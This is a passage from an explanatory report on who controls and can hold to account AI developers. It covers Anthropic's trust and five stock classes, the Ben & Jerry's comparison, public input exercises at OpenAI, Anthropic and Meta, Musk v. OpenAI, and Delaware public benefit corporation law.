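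In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) studied the versions of Anthropic's corporate charter from 2021 onwards. They found that investors couldn't easily outnumber the trust's directors by adding seats. Any change to the size of the board needed the trust's consent, unless the trust elected at least half of the new directors. The trust could also apparently remove its own directors at any time without giving a reason.

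The trust's other powers were modest. It got five days' notice of certain major transactions but couldn't veto them, whereas the OpenAI Foundation can block a sale of OpenAI's business. Anthropic's investors also had a private agreement listing certain decisions that needed either the approval of a particular director, whom investors apparently chose, or the votes of at least 61% of the board. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board, so they couldn't make those decisions alone. Fried and Reiter point out that if the list was long enough, the trust's majority could have blocked major decisions but not made any on its own.

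The charter didn't settle the main question, which is what majority of stockholders could override the trustees. Anthropic still hadn't revealed this in May 2026.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Three weeks later it offered 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It now has five classes of stock (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*; Mowshowitz).

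| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
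| N | Google, Amazon and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Generally none | Yes |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders hold their special share through a company called Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of the seven can therefore decide how to cast the share's 50.1% of the general vote. Together, the founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly a tenth of the company.

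The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, says that issuing more stock won't dilute the founders' new voting power, and that this power doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own.

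Because of the founders' share, a profit-seeking investor could buy every ordinary share on the market and still lose a general vote. This solves one problem that worried the early critics by protecting Anthropic's mission from investors, but it doesn't protect the mission from the founders.

The founders' control ends once most of them have left. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the special share then disappears and the board divides into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Employees lose their Class E votes at the same time. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he thinks this will happen well after Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world. If so, the trust will be strongest only after Anthropic has made the decisions the trust was designed for.

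Because the trust, an outside body, elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under the rules of the Nasdaq stock exchange and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is a founder and the sister of Dario Amodei, the chief executive.

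### Who can abolish the trust?

Under the 2023 terms, the trustees and the stockholders can change the trust by agreement. At first, the trustees and the board could also do this, until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of directors. A supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and presumably remove them altogether.

Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This fits the unusual design of Class E, which gives employees a vote on special matters and nothing else. But it is one commentator's reading of the prospectus, and how large a majority they would need is less clear than who could supply it.

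Suppose an override needed two-thirds of the votes, and Anthropic counted them as it does on general matters. Outside investors have less than half the votes, so they couldn't override the trustees without the founders. The founders would need the votes from their special share plus only about a third of the rest. If the threshold were three-quarters, they would need about half of the rest. These thresholds are invented, and a separate rule may apply to votes on the trust.

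Fried and Reiter call the override a "kill switch" for investors. Before the prospectus came out, they expected a listing to dilute the founders' stake, making it harder for the founders to stop other investors from using the override. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders ended up with the main part of the override power. If so, investors would be unlikely to succeed in overriding the trust if the founders opposed them, but the founders could override it with the employees' support.

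### A dispute over a dangerous model

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model, but the trust's four directors want to delay it for six months. The founders and most investors think the delay is a mistake.

The four directors in the trust's seats can win a vote of the seven-member board if they agree. But according to Fried and Reiter, one of the four in April 2026 was Daniela Amodei. If she still holds one of those seats and sides with the managers, the board votes four to three against the delay. The trustees might then replace her, although Mowshowitz describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the others, so the trustees may not be equally free to remove every director.

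If the board approves the delay, the law supports the directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it has warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. The founders couldn't use their 50.1% to dismiss the trust's directors at a shareholders' meeting, because it doesn't apply to those seats. If managers released the model anyway, the board could fire Dario Amodei, though the trustees couldn't do so directly.

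The founders would then have to give in or change the trust. To change it, they would need to win over enough employees, which could take weeks while the model stayed unreleased. They could also threaten to resign and take much of the staff with them, as Altman's supporters did at OpenAI in 2023. At the time, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. He was right that its structure is different, but Anthropic's employees could overrule the trust without quitting, by voting with the founders, and the directors would know this before they voted for a delay.

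If the founders wanted the delay and only the investors objected, the trust's directors could vote for it, the founders would have a majority of shareholder votes, and ordinary shareholders could do little except sell. Insulating a company from its investors is valuable because much of the pressure to release models early comes from the need to repay them. But it leaves the public relying mainly on the judgment of the seven founders, who may be able to remove the trust as a check on them.

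### How the trust has used its powers

The trust was slow to fill its seats. Under the charter, it could elect a majority of the board from May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic raised $6 billion. Based on TIME's figures, the company had probably raised that much by 2024. Anthropic did not announce until 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority, after Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

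The majority lasted less than six weeks. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, stepped down on 22 May. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics who reviewed the trust's record before the listing, calculated that this left the trust with three of the six directors, and concluded that Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei as one of them. If so, the trust's majority of four had included a co-founder. The trustees may have thought her the best person for the job, but she can hardly be an independent check on the founders.

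The trust has also had vacancies. It is designed to have five trustees, but it had three in January 2026, and Kingston still counted three after the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined. The others were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist. If the trustees decide by majority, two of these three people can choose most of Anthropic's directors.

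None of the three is a specialist in keeping AI systems under control. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, was such a specialist, but he has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Kingston thinks the current trustees cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but have less expertise in the risk of losing control of AI, although he notes that Bernanke has endorsed a book warning about it. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Trustees who can't judge a technical warning for themselves must rely on the company or on directors they have appointed.

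The trust has a formal right to notice of major corporate transactions, but not of new model releases. The trustees can ask about a release, but they first have to know that it is coming and may be dangerous.

The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or blocked a decision by Anthropic's managers. It was in place when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and no disagreement became public. As with OpenAI's safety committee, managers may have changed other plans because they expected objections. But the trust took years to fill its seats, so it probably wasn't putting its directors under much pressure.

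### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

According to Fried and Reiter, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's was the only company before Anthropic and OpenAI to let people who chose their own successors override its investors for the sake of a mission that could conflict sharply with profit.

The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To secure the deal, it agreed to a board of 11 members, nine of whom would choose their own successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and for protecting its brand. Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

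The two sides kept their disputes private for about 20 years. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2021, the board decided that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. It objected to sales in Israeli-controlled territory beyond the country's 1967 borders, and the licensee said Israeli law prohibited refusing to sell there.

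Unilever opposed the decision. The chief executive it had appointed added a sentence to the announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board told NBC it hadn't approved that sentence. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, and customers organised boycotts. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 it gave the Israeli licensee everything he needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, including in the disputed territory. It spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025, and Ben & Jerry's removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, that December.

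The board had therefore hurt investors and also made permanent the sales it wanted to stop. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble". Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, and he and Reiter are very critical of the board, arguing, for example, that its decision went beyond the "historical social mission" that Unilever had agreed to respect. But the board clearly failed to achieve its own goal.

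### Why give investors an override?

People usually worry that the company's need for investors' money will make such guardians do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that they may also do too much. A company can't easily reward guardians for success, because nobody can measure progress towards a goal as broad as benefiting humanity. Guardians also answer to nobody who could stop them from pursuing a cause too far. Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's crisis of 2023 as a second example. The directors nearly destroyed investors' stakes, and some of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers later left to start companies that could compete with it.

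On this view, Anthropic's override is sensible because it discourages directors from acting unreasonably. Fried and Reiter don't expect investors to use it when humanity is really in danger, because investors would be in danger too, and abolishing the trust at such a moment could bring public anger or government intervention. Investors who can't override a guardian may also look for another way to escape its control. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to list at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change their agreement with it.

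An obvious objection is that the trust offers very little protection if investors can remove it. A warning is most useful before a disaster, when the danger is still uncertain, but a six-month delay has an immediate and obvious cost. Investors who don't believe the warning would think the directors unreasonable, and Fried and Reiter expect investors to use the override in exactly that situation. Fried and Reiter accept that the override makes the trust less able to carry out its mission.

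Ben & Jerry's is also an imperfect comparison. Its board had authority over the mission and the brand but didn't choose the chief executive, so the board and Unilever had to fight whenever a question involved both the mission and the business. Anthropic's trust elects most of a single board, which can weigh safety and profit together and then instruct managers. The trustees don't sit on that board and must consider investors' interests. These features already make a reckless decision less likely, which also weakens the case for an override.

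Two failures in three cases show that a guardian who acts alone and badly can lose, but they are too few to show that guardians without an override usually fail. An override that required independent evidence of misconduct, or an outside body's agreement, could deal with reckless trustees without letting the people they restrain remove them for doing their job.

### Promises to give away shares

Anthropic's leaders have also pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If all seven founders did this, they would give away about $113 billion at the offering price, more than four times the OpenAI Foundation's initial commitment of $25 billion.

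The legal force of such a pledge depends on its form. If a founder has only announced an intention to give, no particular charity could easily sue for the money. As with a windfall clause, a signed promise to a named charity would be stronger, and shares already handed over would be safest. A founder who has made only a personal pledge could also wait decades to pay without breaking it.

The pledges may make the founders less likely to resist a costly safety measure. Dario Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, he would lose about $2 billion on paper, but only $400 million of that would be money he plans to keep. But people who expect to do a lot of good with their money may be just as keen to see it grow.

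Mowshowitz reports that employees who pledge shares to charity get Class E votes based almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged. Those with the most votes will therefore keep less of any profit from a rushed release, so they may be more willing than other shareholders to side with the trust. But they also work for the founders, and may have joined Anthropic because they trust them.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds non-voting stock, so it can share in Anthropic's success without gaining any say over what the company does. The stock turns into ordinary voting shares when the fund sells it to an outsider. The founders, by contrast, could give away every share they own and still control 50.1% of the general vote.

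## Has public input ever bound a developer?

Directors, trustees and founders control OpenAI and Anthropic, and people who own no shares have no vote on any of them. In 2016 Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He added that if he weren't part of OpenAI, he would want to know why its leaders got to decide what happened to him. In *Sam Altman, then and now*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes the remark and asks what became of the plan.

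Since 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic have consulted thousands of people, mostly about how chatbots should behave. The answers have changed some details of their systems, but neither company had to follow them.

### What developers have said about public control

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2023 with *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults" for AI systems. Within those bounds, individual users would have a lot of control. They admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a process for making these decisions. According to The Business Standard's *OpenAI is exploring collective decisions on AI, like Wikipedia entries*, Brockman compared the idea to Wikipedia, where people with different views have to agree on what an entry says.

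Altman has also suggested that major governments and international institutions could write a "governing document" for developers to follow, according to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*. Unlike an elected board, which can take up new questions as they arise, a document covers only what its writers thought of. Somebody also has to interpret it, and if the developer does, the developer keeps much of its power.

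Altman said in June 2023 that people shouldn't trust OpenAI if, "years down the road", it hadn't worked out how to start democratizing control. The campaigning blog post *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly* (2023) quotes this remark, which he made more than three years ago.

Anthropic has promised less. Its *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that developers play an "outsized role" in choosing the values of AI systems, and describes the company's experiment as a way to explore how democratic processes can influence AI.

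### From advice to a binding decision

A company can consult thousands of people without giving them any power. The planning scholar Sherry Arnstein made this point in 1969 with her "ladder" of citizen participation, which ranks methods by how much authority they give people. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI and places user surveys and one-off consultations in the middle, among forms of tokenism, because they create no enforceable right to influence the result.

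*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more precise scale, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The paper's example is a set of rules about how AI systems may try to persuade people.

| Level | The public's role | How the rules on persuasion come about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes them |
| 1 | Informs | People make recommendations when the company asks, and the company interprets them as it likes |
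| 2 | Specifies | People write rules that take effect unless the company changes or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds | The people's rules take effect unless they prove infeasible |
| 4 | Binds automatically | A binding process starts whenever a set condition is met, such as plans to deploy a new model |
| 5 | Governs the process | The public also controls when and how such processes happen |

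A company could also promise to answer every recommendation publicly and give its reasons. This duty falls between Levels 1 and 2, because the company must explain its decisions but can still reject any recommendation.

A higher level isn't always better, because a binding process with badly informed or unrepresentative participants commits the company to a poor decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately from its power.

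### Four exercises that advised

The best-documented public input exercises by OpenAI and Anthropic are all at Level 1. Ovadya and colleagues rate Anthropic's exercise Level 1, and OpenAI's three also fit their definition of that level.

| Exercise | Who took part | What the company asked | What it did with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams, each expected to involve at least 500 people | How could a democratic process set rules for AI? | Shared the results and planned a team to build on them |
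| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | What rules should a chatbot follow? | Trained a research model on them and used one principle in a released model |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of several answers should a chatbot give? | Adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest |
| OpenAI's nonprofit commission, 2025 | Five commissioners, who consulted more than 500 people and 100 organisations | What should OpenAI's charity work on? | Thanked the commissioners and promised to keep listening |

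**OpenAI's grants.** OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered teams $100,000 each to design and test a democratic process. It suggested questions such as when a chatbot should give medical advice or offer emotional support. OpenAI said the experiments were "not (at least for now) intended to be binding" and that it cared more about the methods than the answers. It acknowledged that people could also deliberate about AI's economic impact and how to distribute its benefits, but left those subjects out because it wanted questions it could test by changing a model's behaviour.

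Nearly 1,000 teams applied for OpenAI's grants for democratic input to AI. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports some encouraging results. One team's process produced guidelines on divisive subjects, including vaccines, that more than 72% of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents supported. Two teams found that taking part made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. But several teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some also found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI, and most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access.

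**Anthropic's public constitution.** Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that its employees wrote. In an experiment, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to produce an alternative list from public input. Participants suggested statements and voted on one another's through an online platform called Polis. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

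The organisers first removed statements that were duplicates, off topic or impossible to implement, which left 275. Polis then sorted the participants into two groups with different patterns of opinion. Each statement's score was

share of group A that agreed × share of group B that agreed

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of about 0.723. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other would have scored 0.72 and just missed the cutoff, even though more than 80% of all participants agreed with it.

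To be included, a statement needed strong support in both groups, however small one of them was. This made the process more demanding than a kind of majority rule, which is how *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it. The drawback is that contested statements dropped out, leaving the hardest disagreements for the developer to settle. For example, the public constitution includes neither a statement that AI should put the common good above individual rights nor one that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare.

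About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's principles did about as well in language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less bias on all nine social dimensions that Huang and colleagues tested. These were small research models, and the researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either followed its principles. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that letting the public write the rules makes a model less capable.

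The organisers also decided what counted as a rule. For example, they removed a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. They had a reasonable case, since training a chatbot to prefer some answers over others can't determine who uses it. But the restriction meant participants could influence only what the chatbot said, not who could use it or who controlled it.

**OpenAI's Model Spec survey.** The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which each participant ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts, without reading the Spec or voting on it. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec, and found that the participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual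 or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied the answers. It had also trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which may have made the model agree with people more than the text of the Spec alone would justify. OpenAI acknowledges this, and also that it never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

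OpenAI staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company decided which to adopt in an internal review. It said it set some aside "based on principle or feasibility". Experts may be the best judges of feasibility, but OpenAI was asking the public about principles. The company also said it was less likely to change the highest-ranking rules in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others.

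In April 2025 OpenAI appointed advisers, including the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, to a commission on its charitable work. At the time, OpenAI still planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, and Goldman (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* that the company needed support for that plan. The commissioners had 90 days and chose to have no contact with Altman.

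The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) gave advice on much more than grants. Its report urges OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's independence and give ordinary people influence over decisions about AI. According to Newsday, the commissioners also said that AI was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern, and recommended that everyday people govern the nonprofit and that its leader always be a human being. The recommendations weren't binding, and OpenAI's board praised the commissioners' work in its published reply but didn't commit to any particular recommendation.

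The nonprofit did keep control of the business, but the commission deserves little credit, because OpenAI had dropped its plan to end that control two months before the report came out. Some of the Foundation's later grants, such as those for work on jobs and the economy, fit the commission's priorities. The proposal about who should govern has fared worse, since most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business.

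### Binding decisions at Facebook and Meta

Facebook, now called Meta, once let its users vote on changes to its rules. The result was binding only if at least 30% of users took part. In 2012 the company proposed to end these votes and held a final one on the proposal. It had about a billion users by then, so some 300 million had to vote for the result to be binding. Most of those who voted wanted to keep the system, but turnout fell far short of the threshold and Facebook abolished it.

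Users could make a binding decision in principle, but the turnout threshold made every vote advisory in practice, and it became harder to reach as Facebook grew. The rising threshold protected the company from its users, whereas the one in Anthropic's trust was meant to protect the trust from investors. Facebook had a reasonable argument that a tiny, self-selected minority shouldn't decide for a billion people. It could have addressed that problem by asking a random sample, which needs no minimum turnout, but it dropped binding votes altogether.

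Meta's Oversight Board has lasted longer. Its outside experts review Meta's decisions to remove or keep individual posts. If the board rules that Meta should restore a post, Meta must do so. Ovadya and colleagues place this power at Level 4. If the board recommends changing the rule under which Meta removed the post, Meta has promised to respond but can refuse.

Meta's Oversight Board shows that a large technology company can bind itself to outsiders' decisions and keep operating normally. It also suggests that a company is more willing to give up decisions that matter little to its business. Restoring one post has almost no effect on Meta, whereas a new policy could affect billions of posts and a good deal of revenue.

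The board also doesn't represent the public. It is a small group of experts with binding power, and Ovadya and colleagues note that Meta didn't design it to be representative. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only inform Meta's decisions.

### Why developers keep the final say

Developers have serious reasons not to bind themselves. One is that a company that had to consult the public before every change might fall behind rivals that didn't, including rivals in less democratic countries. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes can be slow but don't have to be. OpenAI's exercises partly support this, because the company gave its grant teams about three months to build and test a process, and its commission 90 days. That is too slow for an emergency, but fast enough to settle general rules that would apply to many models.

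Expertise is a better reason for developers to keep the final say. When OpenAI reviewed the results of its Model Spec survey, it considered dangers that participants could not see from a few sample conversations, such as the risk that a more permissive rule would let someone manipulate people on a massive scale. A public vote could easily miss this. But participants can hear from experts before they decide, as juries do, and a company could keep a veto for dangers that it had specified in advance. OpenAI instead saw the answers first and then decided which objections were good enough.

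It is also hard to say who "the public" is. Anthropic consulted only Americans who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, and OpenAI's survey required people to read English. If either exercise had been binding, a small and unrepresentative group would have made rules for users around the world. That is a reason to use larger samples and repeat the process as opinions change, not to leave the decision with a company's staff, who are a much smaller and less representative group.

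One could also argue that elected governments already represent the public, and that companies shouldn't set up private substitutes. OpenAI itself described its grants as a complement to regulation. Ovadya and colleagues agree that regulation is essential, but point out that companies can act faster and that their systems cross borders. A law also has the advantage over a company's consultation that the company can't cancel it.

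These reasons explain well why developers would keep decisions that need speed or expertise, but not why the public still has so small a role in questions of value that don't need a quick answer. Research on public agencies suggests a less flattering explanation. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that agencies have become very good at documenting what communities say about AI without letting it constrain them, and that consultation more often reinforces existing arrangements than changes them. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) adds that frameworks for governing AI rarely include a concrete way to tie public input to changes in a system.

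Companies aren't public agencies, and OpenAI did change its Model Spec after the survey. But OpenAI and Anthropic mostly asked questions where following the public's answer would require them to give up little. Neither company let participants decide whether to release a model that might earn billions of dollars, or when the company's leaders should hand over control.

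## Who could enforce these promises in court?

The people OpenAI and Anthropic consulted gained no legal claim against either company. To enforce a promise in court, someone must have standing, prove that the developer broke a legal duty, and ask for a remedy the court has the power to order.

OpenAI says its primary duty is to humanity, but courts generally don't let people sue a charity when their only complaint is that it was supposed to help everyone, because otherwise anybody could sue any charity. Enforcement therefore falls to people and offices with a more specific connection to the promise, and all of them have reasons not to act.

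| Possible enforcer | What it must show | What a court could order | Why it might not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, for a charity | Directors misused the charity's assets or neglected its mission | Return of assets, removal of directors, a halt to a deal | Few staff, political pressure, the state's interest in keeping the company |
| Donors | They gave money for a particular purpose, and the charity abandoned it | Return of money to the charity, reversal of a deal | Most have little at stake, and many have no standing |
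| A charity's directors | Their fellow directors broke their duties | Much the same as for an attorney general | They would be suing colleagues who can outvote them |
| A public benefit corporation's shareholders | Directors failed to balance profit with the public's interests | A halt to a decision, rarely damages | Breaking the promise may raise the share price |
| Parties to a contract | The developer broke a term of the contract | Damages, sometimes an order to perform | They may gain more by agreeing to drop the term |
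| Consumer regulators | The company misled customers or did business unlawfully | Penalties, changes to how the company operates | Promises about power are far from their usual work |
| Securities regulators and investors | The company misled investors about something important | Penalties, compensation for investors | They are protecting investors, not the public |
| Members of the public | The conduct harmed them personally | Compensation or an order to stop | Few can show a loss of their own |

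### Directors, contract parties and donors

A charity's directors are well placed to know whether it is keeping its promises. California lets a single director of a charity sue the others for misusing its assets, although the OpenAI Foundation might argue that this law doesn't apply to it because it is incorporated in Delaware. Among the Foundation's directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would have the least to lose by suing, because they aren't also directors of the business. But a lawsuit could end the cooperation they rely on to learn about safety problems.

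Contracts give a clearer right to sue, but often to people who would rather see the promise broken. OpenAI's early investors agreed that the Charter would take priority over their returns, but if OpenAI put profit first, they would have trouble showing that they had lost money. A windfall clause would at least give the right to sue to a recipient who wants the promised share of profits, though courts struggle to value profits that don't exist yet.

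People who donate to a charity normally give up any say over how the money is used. To sue later, they usually have to show that the gift came with a condition or that they kept some right over its use. OpenAI has few recent donors who could try to sue. The donor who did sue was Elon Musk, who by then owned a competing company.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued it in 2024. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI commit the breach.

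Musk wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their leadership roles, and undo the restructuring, according to Gold and Delouya in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. CBS News puts the sum at $150 billion. These remedies would have changed OpenAI far more than anything the attorneys general obtained.

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued. Getting such an order, called a *preliminary injunction*, normally requires showing that you will probably win, which is harder than showing that the case deserves a trial, so her refusal left the main question open. In January 2026 she denied OpenAI's request to end the case without a trial, as Daily Journal's *Judge allows Elon Musk's fraud suit against OpenAI to proceed* (2026) reported. But OpenAI had completed its restructuring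 six months before the trial began that spring, so the court would have had to undo a finished deal instead of preventing one.

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no commitment that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company. According to CBS News, the law professors John Coates and Daniel Hemel told the court that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit, and Coates estimated that it was worth around $200 billion to the nonprofit.

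On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for the trust claim, August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim and November 2021 for a third claim. The jury found that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of as early as 2021.

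The jury's verdict was only advisory, because judges decide claims of this kind themselves. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and said so much evidence supported it that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot".

OpenAI won, but neither the jury nor the judge decided whether it had broken a charitable promise. Under the verdict form, jurors were to skip that question if they found that the claims came too late, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. Musk's statement that Altman and Brockman stole a charity therefore remains an allegation.

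Musk said he would appeal, but he couldn't do so immediately because the judge had set aside other claims, including antitrust claims, for a second phase. On 19 May he asked her to make the first result final so that he could appeal it separately. According to Mondaq, she had not done so by mid-August 2026, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. An appeal that Musk's company xAI filed around the same time concerns a different case, about trade secrets. The judge had also appointed a mediator to help settle the whole dispute. If the two sides settle, a court may never rule on whether OpenAI broke its promise to Musk.

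### When a promise erodes slowly

OpenAI announced its for-profit company publicly in 2019, which weakens Musk's complaint that the judge had given people a licence to loot charities if they could keep it quiet for a few years. Time limits also serve a good purpose, because memories fade, documents disappear, and other people make plans assuming that an old arrangement is lawful.

However, these time limits work much better for a sudden breach than for gradual change. If the three-year limit had run separately from each step OpenAI took, the deadline for challenging the company it created in 2019 would have passed in March 2022. The deadline would have been January 2026 for Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment of January 2023, and would be October 2028 for the 2025 restructuring.

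A donor who sued in 2019 could have shown little harm, because investors' profits were capped and the nonprofit was still in charge. One who waited until the cap was removed could challenge only the last step, and OpenAI could compare that step with the arrangement just before it rather than with the charity of 2015.

Musk said he did not understand how far OpenAI had changed until 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier because he had been so close to the company. Well-informed donors are the most able to prove a case, but the more a donor knows, the sooner the time limit for suing may start to run. California's attorney general is in a stronger position because state law generally allows that office ten years to sue over a charitable trust.

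### Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations

No charity controls Anthropic, so its shareholders matter more as possible enforcers. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against the public's interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets no specific weight for either.

The law also strongly protects directors. A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". So a judge would ask whether any sensible person could have approved the decision, not whether it was the best one.

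For example, suppose Anthropic's directors read in a report that a new model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. They release the model anyway because a delay would cost $10 billion. A court might well uphold their decision, since they had considered the risk and some reasonable people might accept it. A lawsuit would have a much better chance if the directors had never asked for the report.

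Shareholders could also try to show that a director had a conflict of interest. But owning stock in the company doesn't by itself count as a conflict, so even Dario Amodei, who owns billions of dollars of shares, could qualify as disinterested.

If directors have no conflict of interest, their failure to balance these interests doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the company's charter says so. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, so a judge would be more likely to stop a decision than to make directors pay damages for it.

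Under the law, a company's public benefit purpose does not give its directors a duty to members of the public. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the public benefit against other interests, and they must own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

Anthropic's listing therefore let far more people sue over the balance. At the offering price, 2% of the company was worth about $22 billion, but a $2 million stake was enough to sue. That was about 24,100 shares, which a small charity could afford. OpenAI isn't listed, so anyone suing over the balance there would need about $25 billion of stock at its November valuation.

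Shareholders may also struggle to find out what directors did. A public benefit corporation has to report on its progress only every two years, and only to its shareholders, unless its charter or bylaws require more. Willison points out that Anthropic, unlike a nonprofit, doesn't have to file public documents with the tax authority every year.

### The vote needed to drop public benefit status

Delaware used to make it hard for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation. A guide from AALS (2021), an association of law schools, still lists the situations in which the law required a two-thirds vote. The current law no longer requires this, so the ordinary rule for amending a corporate charter applies, under which the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. Companies can set a higher threshold in their own charters.

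Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they could probably reach a majority on their own. They would first need the board's approval, which the trust's directors could refuse. At OpenAI, the Foundation would probably decide, because the business needs its written approval to change the mission.

A company can also change its stated purpose while keeping its status. In 2021, Anthropic's charter promised advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The newer wording is arguably better suited to preventing a catastrophe, but it is no easier for a judge to apply.

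One section of the law forbids a nonprofit corporation without stockholders from merging with a public benefit corporation. This helps protect OpenAI's structure, because OpenAI can't get rid of the Foundation by merging it into the business.

### What a stock market listing changes

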